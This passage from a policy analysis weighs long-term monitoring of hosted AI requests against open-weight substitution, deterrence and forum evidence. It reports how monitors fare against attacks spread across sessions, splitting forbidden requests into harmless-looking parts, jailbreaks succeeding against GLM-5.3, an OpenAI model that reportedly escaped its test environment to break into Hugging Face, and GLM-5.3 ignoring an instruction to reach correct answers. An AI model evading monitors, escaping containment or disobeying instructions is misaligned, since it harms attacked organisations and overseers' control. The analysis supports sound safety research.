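Stored history also lets a provider investigate earlier activity once it detects misuse, a benefit that none of these detection tests measures. If someone makes an obviously harmful request on day 29, a single-request check can stop it. The previous four weeks of records may then show who the victims are and which other accounts took part. Anthropic uncovered the thirty-target operation in roughly this way. This kind of investigation is possible even if the monitor noticed nothing during the first 28 days, as long as the provider kept the records.

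### Whether more history helps

A longer record contains more evidence but also more irrelevant material. Several experiments have varied how much history a monitor is given, and most found that adding history without selecting from it helps little or makes monitoring worse.

Brown and colleagues encountered this problem in their 2025 benchmark, which followed one user at a time. Their simplest monitor read the user's most recent requests, always fewer than 100. It worked when about half of those requests were harmful, but failed when harmless requests greatly outnumbered harmful ones, because the harmful ones were no longer among the most recent. They then had the monitor keep the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores from a history of between 10 and 400, and read those together. With a large model as judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a small one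 it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depended heavily on how well the judge could connect the requests. Large amounts of harmless activity could still sharply raise the false positive rate.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) compares three ways of monitoring the same history for 26 attacks whose evidence is spread across several sessions. One monitor judged each session separately, and another read the complete log of 20 to 40 sessions. The full-log monitor caught five attacks that the first had missed but missed six that the first had caught, so it caught one fewer overall. When the same model read a selection of 50 items from the log, it caught 19 of the 26. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar result by Hills and colleagues (2026), who studied an AI agent that spread a hidden task over many changes to a program. A monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught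 the task, but one that was only shown more history did not.

The effect appears even within a single session. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for misbehaving agents. A language model judge caught 58% of cases when it saw only the current step, 62% when it also saw the previous five, and 60% when it saw the full history. These differences are small, but showing the judge the full history did not work best.

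Security teams that search computer logs for intruders have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) varies how long a user or device stays under suspicion after an odd event. When the half-life of that suspicion increased from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day and a measure of recall fell from 0.56 to 0.33, because harmless oddities built up faster than evidence of attacks. The paper recommends adding a separate detector for slow attacks rather than lengthening the half-life in the ordinary detector. *HSMLog* (2026), which studies logs from devices that guard encryption keys, also found that recall dropped once the window grew beyond 20 events. These results are only suggestive, since neither experiment involved requests to an AI model and both used spans much shorter than 30 days.

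These results show that a provider gets little from a long record unless it builds something that can pick out the relevant parts. With such a tool, a provider might keep the few most suspicious items for months and delete the rest within days. But a single-request score decides what to keep, so a project made of innocent-looking pieces would lose most of them in the first week. *Magnet* instead records the capabilities a user has accumulated, based on the model's outputs and the effects of its tools, because a user can easily make a request's stated purpose sound harmless. A provider might be able to keep that kind of record after deleting the text it came from, although nobody seems to have tested this over months.

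The TwinGate experiments come closest to testing the effect of window length. Sun and colleagues assumed that the provider has no account information and must connect requests by content alone. They trained one model to represent the pieces of a harmful goal similarly even when they concern different subjects, and used another to recognise repeats of requests the system had already judged. The system caught more than 76% of harmful goals, on average at about the third piece, with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

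They then varied how many past requests the system could store, spacing the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible in the stream. Its performance relative to a system with unlimited memory held up well when it could store only 25% of the traffic, began to fall noticeably at 15%, and dropped severely at 10%.

The system merged similar requests into a single entry and kept that entry whenever a new request matched it, so traces of old requests survived in compressed form. The experiment also measured storage as a share of a finite stream of requests, which doesn't translate into days. It therefore doesn't show that a week of records is nearly as good as a month. In a separate speed test, one graphics processor could hold about six million past requests. At the test's rate of 1,000 requests a second, that is 100 minutes of traffic, while thirty days would bring about 2.6 billion requests.

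No published study appears to have measured how much more misuse a monitor finds when its window is lengthened by days or weeks, so the benefit of going from seven days to thirty, or from thirty to sixty, is unmeasured. However, there is good experimental evidence that comparing sessions and accounts catches attacks that single-request checks miss, and a sound argument that some projects unfold too slowly to fit in a short window.

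A provider could measure how window length affects detection without collecting new data. It could replay stored traffic from confirmed campaigns through the same monitor with windows of two, seven, fourteen and thirty days, and report the recall and false positive rate for each. The test would miss campaigns too slow to detect within the longest stored period, and any the provider never discovered. Even so, if the seven-day window found nearly everything the thirty-day window did, detection would give the provider little reason to keep the other 23 days of traffic.

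## What open-weight models can and cannot replace

The best open-weight models still trail the best hosted ones. The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match a level the best hosted model has already reached. Estimates from 2026 range from about three to seven months, depending on the kind of work tested and how strictly the researchers define a match. The lag matters because critics of long-term monitoring assume that an open-weight model is good enough for whatever a capable actor wants to do.

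### How far behind open-weight models are

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from benchmarks, or standard tests, covering many kinds of work into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and identified the last date on which no model had been significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date.

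This standard is lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Each score has a margin of error of several points, so a small change in the rule can change the measured lag by months.

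Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Companies with closed models also keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

A general index is a weak guide to any one kind of misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, covers only cyberattacks. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from what a data analyst could attempt to what requires ten years' security experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

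AISI also tested the models on long attacks against simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and on average got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Nobody defends the simulated networks, so a model that gets through one could still fail against a well-protected company.

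The resulting gap of four to seven months is smaller than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI did not assume the gap would keep shrinking. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded, and its comparison could not show how soon open-weight models would match them.

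Later tests had mixed results. In July, a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest hosted models on cyber tasks. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

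Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a benchmark built from real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, so an open-weight model caught up on this benchmark in under five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but tests by others also found that GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

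A wider set of cyber tests gives a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis from October 2026, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 performs at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts and found a lag of about 5.7 months.

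| Measure | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Hacking tasks timed against human experts | 5.7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Combined index of cyber tests, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

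The two measures use different tests, so the October figure does not prove that the lag has grown since July. But nothing in these numbers suggests the lag is about to disappear.

The lag in months is also a poor measure of how much worse the open-weight model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on another general index in June. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. When the best closed models improve suddenly, an open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still be far less capable.

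Lyptus measured how long a task, in expert working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2024 that length has doubled every 5.7 months, which is also the lag between open-weight and closed models, so the best open-weight model should manage tasks roughly half as long as the best closed one. A bigger computing budget also helps. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus let it process ten million tokens instead of two million, an improvement that would take about ten months at the usual pace. If open-weight models gain as much from a bigger budget, a patient attacker could make up much of the lag by spending more, though someone using a hosted model could spend more too.

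### Which tasks still need the newest model

An attacker cares less about how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones on average than about whether a particular model can do a particular job. Once an open-weight model is good enough for the job, a stronger hosted model adds little, and monitoring the hosted model prevents little harm.

For much ordinary crime, such as writing fake invoices or exploiting a three-year-old flaw, an open-weight model from last winter is probably about as useful as the best hosted model. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a newsletter for people who defend computer systems, says that attackers already use AI to improve fraudulent emails and clone websites. He had not seen a rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws, and he guesses that opportunistic attackers don't need such flaws because companies leave known ones unrepaired for years.

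Other tasks have only recently become possible without a hosted model. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The company offered it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers had used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, so anyone who can work out the flaw from the code has a short time to attack.

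Open-weight models are still harder to use in place of closed ones for long attacks that a model carries out alone. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once each. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and it followed a progression the company had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.3 could still help with the other 10 attacks, because a person can take over where it gets stuck.

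The attacker's skill therefore affects how good a substitute the open-weight model is. An experienced hacker may need help only with the tedious parts, so a model that stalls at step 11 can still save days of work. A beginner who can't do step 12 needs a model that can do it. This supports the critic's premise for the most capable actors doing familiar work, but less skilled people depend more on the best hosted models. Skilled actors also depend on those models for work beyond their own ability, which may include the most damaging projects.

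Safeguards also affect how hosted and open-weight models compare, because an attacker can't use capabilities that a hosted model refuses to provide. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. A safeguarded hosted model could therefore be less useful for an openly harmful task than a weaker open-weight model. People who switch to open-weight models for that reason are avoiding refusals, so a shorter observation window would not bring them back.

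Anthropic presents GLM-5.3 as a serious new danger. If Anthropic is right, the value of long-term monitoring has shifted since April to detecting misuse that requires capabilities the newest hosted models have and GLM-5.3 lacks.

### Projects that outlast the lag

Long observation windows are meant to catch slow projects, but the longer a project takes, the more time open-weight models have to match the hosted model it relies on. Suppose a project takes six months and requires the capabilities of the newest hosted model, which open-weight models match four months after its release. Someone who starts on release day needs the hosted model for the first four months, but can finish the last two with an open-weight model on a private machine.

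If the lag is *L* months and the project starts *s* months after the hosted model's release, the project depends on the hosted model for *L* − *s* months, or for its whole length if the project is shorter than that. The table gives this time for lags of four and seven months.

| Length of project | 4-month lag, starts at once | 4-month lag, starts 3 months later | 7-month lag, starts at once | 7-month lag, starts 3 months later |
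|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The six-month project needs the hosted model for only one month if the lag is four months and the project starts late, but for all six if the lag is seven months and the project starts early. Researchers have measured both lags in 2026, so the uncertainty about the lag greatly affects how long the project depends on the hosted model.

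The windows providers use are shorter than either lag. The four requests in the earlier example, sent three weeks apart, take nine weeks. With a four-month lag, someone could start such a project about eight weeks after the hosted model's release and still finish before an open-weight model caught up. The timing argument is therefore a strong objection to keeping records for a year to catch year-long projects, but a much weaker one to windows of 30 to 90 days if the project needs a recent capability.

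Someone who switches to an open-weight model halfway through a harmful project keeps the code, notes and plans from the first half. If the provider doesn't recognize that the person's requests are connected until the fifth month, the person may have already stopped using the account and continued the work on the other model. The provider could still warn the intended victims if it has kept the earlier requests, but if it deletes requests after 30 days, most of them will be gone.

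A patient actor can also wait for a capable enough open-weight model and do the whole project on it. If open-weight models lag by four months, the six-month project ends in month ten instead of month six. AISI calls this delay "preparation time", because defenders with access to the best hosted models can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Like the delay after a ban, this delay matters mainly when the attacker's opportunity expires.

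The wait is longer than the measured lag because the measurements start from release dates. Someone who wants to switch still has to obtain the new model, find out whether it suits the job and get it running.

### Hardware, cost and other people's servers

Running the strongest open-weight models takes much more than a home computer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion parameters, which fill 640 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, 320 at one byte, and 160 at half a byte, though rounding the parameters to half a byte can make the model worse. A good graphics card in a home computer has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Reports of the model's size differ, and a model twice as large would need twice the memory.

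Many open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each word they produce. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion at a time. This makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but it hardly reduces the memory required, because the machine usually has to keep all the parameters loaded.

A server with eight data-centre graphics cards of 80 gigabytes each can hold GLM-5.3 at one byte per parameter, with room for long conversations. If each card rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,300 for thirty days of continuous use. A state agency or an established criminal group can easily afford that, but it is a serious expense for a single fraudster. Renting also leaves the cloud company with a record of the customer and the payment, even if the company never sees the prompts.

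For occasional use, paying a host by the token is far cheaper than renting a private server. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The assumed rent for the private server would cover about 375 such runs of GLM-5.2. Kumari also reports that Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, combine two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model. The $20.40 is also based on Z.ai's prices for its own hosted service.

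These low prices, often cited as a reason misuse will move to open weights, are for using a model on someone else's servers, where the host could log requests and compare sessions. Many legitimate users accept this. Epoch, for example, ran several of the open-weight models in its index through the hosting companies Fireworks and Together. People can run open-weight models unobserved, but many use a hosting company instead.

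Companies that host open-weight models would be harder to rely on for misuse monitoring than a single developer. The same weights may be available from many hosts in different countries, so a banned customer can move to another host, which doesn't see what the customer did at the previous one. Some hosts also promise not to keep prompts. A company that rents out another developer's weights may feel less responsible for misuse than the developer of a closed model, whose own reputation is at stake.

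Even modest monitoring by hosts would change the earlier calculation of how many harmful projects succeed. In its extreme case, where the open-weight model was a perfect substitute and everyone who got caught tried again, 20 of 100 projects succeeded with or without the long window. If half of the people using open-weight models go through a host, and hosts catch and stop 40% of those, the success rate on open-weight models falls from 20% to 16%. About 18.5 projects then succeed without the long window and 17.4 with it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the long window can prevent harm even when the two models are equally good, as long as someone else can still see some of the people it drives away.

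Only smaller models run on an ordinary desktop computer. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. An actor with little money who insists on privacy may therefore be up to about a year behind the best models, compared with four to seven months for someone with a server. No single model offers the ability of the largest open-weight models, the price of hosted ones and the privacy of a home computer, though the critic's case tends to combine all three.

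### Uren, Lambert and their critics

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on security policy, thinks attempts to restrict access to dangerous models have already failed. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argues that straightforward hacking no longer requires the best models. Its main example is a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren believes the same man could now automate his work to the same degree with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. He calls stopping bad actors from getting dangerous models "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on protecting computer systems.

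Uren accepts that an open-weight model could not run a fully automated campaign on request, and that Kimi K2.5 was worse than the hosted models of its time at finding and exploiting flaws. His claim about Qwen 3.6 is a judgement, since nobody repeated the 14 break-ins with it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also gives some reason for caution. CAISI thought it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

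Seven weeks after Uren wrote, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which supported his view. Fasano and colleagues accept that such models have now arrived, but argue that restriction was still useful. During the months when only selected defenders could use Mythos Preview, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On this view, even a restriction that is bound to fail can be worthwhile if defenders use the time well. Uren and Anthropic seem to agree that strong models will spread, but to disagree about how valuable a few months are.

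Uren is mainly arguing against strict refusals and export bans, so his conclusion doesn't directly apply to monitoring. In his best example of weak safeguards, GPT-5.2 flagged only one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 only nine in more than 1,000 sessions, because the hacker claimed that his targets had authorised the work. Uren concludes that nobody can separate legitimate security work from crime without more context. A monitor that compared sessions could have seen the same customer attacking 14 unrelated companies, which would have given it more of that context than a check on any one session.

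Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and generally favours open models, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that these would have been an acceleration rather than a new kind of risk. As evidence, he cited GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month while little seemed to have changed.

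A run of critical flaws in widely used software was then disclosed in what some people called "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Some critics had objected that serious people never predicted a catastrophe. Lambert answered with quotations from April, including one from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". But he conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it handles software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability in measured terms.

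Lambert largely stands by his view, although he says he is nervous about it and is not a security expert. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit Epoch's researchers built, a criminal would still have to set up a website and get victims to visit it. A wave of disclosures is also ambiguous evidence, because defenders use the same tools to find and report flaws, and a software maker can fix a flaw once someone has disclosed it.

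People also disagree about whether open models help defenders enough to compensate. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an intrusion. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of such releases, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware crews can.

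Whichever side of this dispute is right, long-term monitoring has most to offer for tasks that GLM-5.3 can't do. If Lambert is right, a freely available model at this level does limited damage, and monitoring hosted models at the same level can't prevent very much. If he is wrong, the damage is greater, but the people who cause it can use GLM-5.3 without being watched. Neither side has yet observed the effect of a much stronger model being freely available.

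### What a download cannot replace

Open-weight models can't replace hosted models for some harmful uses. The clearest case is copying a hosted model through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The developer has to send the questions to the hosted model because they want to copy its abilities.

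Checking requests one at a time is poorly suited to detecting this copying, because each question can be an ordinary request for help with mathematics or programming. The signs of copying are the number of questions and how systematically they cover a subject. If someone sends a million questions over 30 days through 1,000 accounts, each account sends about 33 a day, no more than a busy customer, so a provider has to compare accounts to see the pattern. It may not need to keep records for very long to do this. The same million questions sent in three days would be easier to notice, but a copier who spread them over several months would be harder to find with only a week of records.

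Distillation can also shorten the lag itself. Each month that a provider delays the copying of its newest abilities is another month in which people who need them must use a monitored model. If preventing distillation lengthened the lag from four months to five, the six-month project in the earlier example would depend on the hosted model for five months instead of four. Monitoring for copying could therefore make monitoring for other misuse more valuable.

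How much distillation contributes to open-weight models is uncertain. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that the simplest explanation for the model's strength is that Z.ai, which started this line of models years ago, is very good at building them. If that is right, preventing distillation would lengthen open-weight models' lag only a little. The Decoder's report on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation may account for that model's weakness at building exploits. One possible reason is that a distilled model learns mainly from the requests the original is willing to answer, and the leading hosted models refuse many requests for exploits. If so, refusals would help keep the most dangerous abilities from being copied, whether or not providers detected the distillation.

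People can also use weaker open-weight models alongside stronger hosted ones, so open-weight models do not always draw misuse away from monitored services.

A hosted agent can also cause harm that its user never wanted, for example by breaking into a system or ignoring a restriction to complete its task. Deterrence and displacement don't apply here, since no one is planning harm and looking for an unmonitored model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July intrusion in which an OpenAI model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network. The availability of open-weight models did not make that incident less likely, and it gave OpenAI no reason to monitor its own agents less closely.

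But the Hugging Face case is weak support for keeping customers' prompts. The model was in a test environment, and a developer can record everything that happens in its own tests without holding anyone's confidential work. The argument for keeping prompts is stronger when customers' agents work for days or weeks across many sessions, because a provider might notice a gradual departure from instructions that no single session reveals. Customers have reason to want this monitoring, since they may be the first people harmed by an agent that exceeds its instructions.

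Open-weight agents also misbehave. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it remembered from training, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Irregular advises anyone who runs such a model to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions and results. Honest users who download the weights gain privacy, but without a provider they have to do this monitoring themselves.

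## Whether monitored actors stop, stay or move

Someone planning harm may not switch to an open-weight model even when it could do the job. People who learn that a provider compares their requests over weeks can drop the project, carry on and hope to escape notice, or take the work elsewhere. Nobody appears to have measured how many real actors make each choice. The best evidence comes from research on other kinds of crime, and from what security companies saw on criminal forums and attackers' servers in 2026.

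### What deterrence requires

Monitoring deters people only if they know about it, think it is likely to catch them and would lose something if it did. A provider can publicise its monitoring and increase what people lose if they are banned, but it has little control over what they believe about their chances of being caught.

Research on ordinary crime supports the emphasis on detection. The chance of getting caught deters people far more than the punishment does, according to the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. *Deterrence*, a later book chapter by Nagin, adds that almost all this evidence concerns the chance of arrest, and that there is little evidence on whether conviction or prison afterwards makes a difference.

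Nagin also distinguishes between police as sentinels, who discourage crime by being visibly present, and as apprehension agents, who find offenders afterwards. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from the sentinel role. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols in high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. He found much less evidence that catching offenders deters other people.

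A single-request check is more like a patrol because the user is refused at once, while cross-session monitoring is more like detective work because the user notices nothing until the account closes, perhaps weeks later. If the comparison holds, monitoring over a long period deters fewer people than its detection rate would suggest. The delay itself may also weaken deterrence. A paper from the research firm NSI (2024) ranks the speed of punishment second only to its likelihood, although Nagin considers the effect of speed ambiguous even in theory.

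Policing research may also overstate how much any monitoring deters misuse of AI. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested its entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but Nagin notes that fraud changed less. Most misuse of hosted models is closer to fraud than to street robbery.

Deterrence also depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. *Arrested Development*, a paper on deterrence theory, reports that several studies looked for a link between the actual and perceived risk of punishment and found none. A provider could therefore double the share of campaigns it catches without making anyone more afraid of being caught, and a system that catches almost nothing could still frighten people.

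The blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes two more findings from Nagin's 2013 essay. Novices rate the risk of punishment higher than experienced offenders do, and people who have escaped punishment before worry less about it the next time. If a monitor uses a long observation window, someone who sends innocent-looking pieces of a project for three weeks and hears nothing has reason to think nobody is watching, even if the monitor is about to connect the pieces. Long windows therefore probably deter beginners more than people who have escaped punishment before.

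### What a ban costs

Detection deters nobody if it has no consequences for them. Nagin describes an experiment in which people with unpaid fines faced an imminent threat of jail. Many paid even though the jail term would have been short, a result the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin takes this to mean that a penalty need not be harsh, but must be serious enough to matter. An arrest also has consequences outside the courts, such as family disapproval and job loss, which may be far worse than the sentence. Someone who registered under a false name faces none of these consequences when a provider closes the account.

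Organised groups have made bans even less disruptive to their work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a China-linked group that tried to automate opening premium accounts, and another group that pooled accounts from several providers behind one connection. Google says such methods protect the groups' work from bans.

Criminals also sell accounts to each other. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a seller who offered accounts meant for vetted security professionals, which have fewer restrictions. The price started at $140 and rose to $600. Another forum user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not fully verify these claims.

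Suppose a replacement account costs $500, and a longer monitoring window raises the chance of a ban during a project from 30% to 50%. The expected loss rises from $150 to $250, which a fraudster who hopes to make $10,000 would hardly notice. But if the ban also destroyed weeks of work, or led the provider to give the fraudster's real name to the police, the same person might consider it as bad as losing $10,000. The longer window would then raise the expected loss from $3,000 to $5,000, which could change the decision. These figures are invented, but they show why the same monitoring deters more people when the provider verifies identities or refers serious cases to the police.

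Bans still hinder people who can come back. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), a security company's review of criminal forums, reports that users told people asking for ways past Claude's safeguards that easy public methods no longer existed. They said new methods were expensive to develop because the accounts used for testing eventually get closed. In that case, a ban interrupts the trial and error that an attacker needs, as well as making them pay for another account.

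### Whether crime moves elsewhere

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention to test whether preventing crime in one place displaces it to another. Situational prevention makes a particular crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. The review found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or forms that the project had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. When displacement did occur, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

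The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that these percentages are only a general guide, because many of the evaluations had weak designs and most could not compare the amount of displacement with the gains. Nagin's chapter reports similar results from nine evaluations of extra policing at crime hot spots. Seven found significant reductions in crime, and none found that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets.

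So the critic's third premise, that watched actors move, describes crime in general poorly. But findings about streets may not apply to software. A burglar who changes neighbourhood has to travel, learn when people are out and find somewhere to sell the goods, and the new area may have fewer houses worth robbing. Someone who switches to an open-weight model doesn't have to go anywhere, and any number of people can download the same model. This kind of move is also harder to measure, because researchers can count burglaries in the next neighbourhood but not prompts on a private machine.

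Unlike a burglar, who keeps his skills and tools when he moves, someone who leaves a hosted model may have to work with a weaker one, since open-weight models trail hosted ones by some months.

A police operation against online attack services is a closer comparison. These services, called booters, let customers with little skill pay a few dollars a month to flood someone else's website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022 police seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked what the operators and customers did next.

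More than half of the seized sites returned under new addresses, in a median of one day. The new sites closely resembled the old ones but attracted 80% to 90% less traffic, so many customers did not follow their supplier. Worldwide attacks fell by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most. When police seized another 13 domains in May 2023, all of those sites came back, in a median of two days, and the number of attacks barely changed.

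A small inconvenience therefore deterred many people for a while, but the market recovered. Forum discussions suggested that the repeated operations had some cumulative effect. Customers felt less safe, and some operators left the business. Police had also set up fake booters to make customers unsure which services they could trust.

Vu and colleagues also describe an earlier British campaign that relied only on publicity. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid a few thousand pounds for advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for these services that using one was a crime. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. If people who misuse AI respond in the same way, a provider would have to keep reminding them of its monitoring, and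 one announcement in a privacy policy would do little.

The behavior of booter customers is weak evidence of how skilled attackers would behave. Police think many of these customers are minors, and many wrongly believe they are doing nothing illegal. A warning is news to people who don't know they are breaking the law, but professional extortionists already know that they are.

### What forum users said early in 2026

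At the start of 2026, many people on criminal forums wanted to leave hosted models, but few found it worthwhile. Check Point's review of January and February describes users at all skill levels looking into self-hosting, running an open-weight model on hardware they control. They wanted to avoid content restrictions and account bans, and to keep their work private. The more established users asked what the hardware would cost, whether a local model would give reliable answers, and whether it could produce malware that could evade current defences.

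Users estimated that a private model would cost $5,000 to $50,000, depending on the performance they wanted, and would take three to 12 months to train. They said that without heavy investment the models "hallucinate a lot" (make things up). One vendor of hacking tools, who had the skills and a commercial reason to want a private model, called local deployment "more of a burden than something productive". He still found commercial models useful despite their growing restrictions.

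Most of the discussion was about how to keep using commercial models. People recommended providers they considered less strict, compared experiences of getting banned and discussed splitting a forbidden request into acceptable parts. Some displaced users therefore move from one hosted provider to another. The provider they leave can't tell whether they have done this or moved to a private machine, but the new provider receives their requests and could monitor them.

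*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a much larger study, reached similar conclusions about ordinary cybercriminals. It drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. It found that people mostly adopted mainstream AI products rather than tools built for crime, and that safeguards were having real effects. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts already served them well. They can go back to those scripts instead of switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one. The study leaves out state agencies and serious organised crime, so it provides little evidence about the most capable actors.

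Both studies came out in March 2026, before GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 made open-weight models much better at hacking. Some of the forum users in Check Point's review were running models from 2023, such as an uncensored version of WizardLM, so their complaints partly reflect old software. The complaint about cost may still apply, because stronger open-weight models still need expensive hardware.

The marginal value of a long window depends partly on why people leave. Forum users complained about refusals and bans, and neither Check Point nor ReliaQuest describes anyone choosing a service by how long it keeps prompts. If refusals are what drives people away, a provider with strict single-request checks has already lost them, and lengthening its window from two days to thirty would displace few more. The harmful case in the earlier calculation, where half of all actors go straight to open-weight models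 because of the window, would then be less likely. The forum posts don't settle this, because someone who objects to "monitoring" may mean any kind.

### Whether they have moved since

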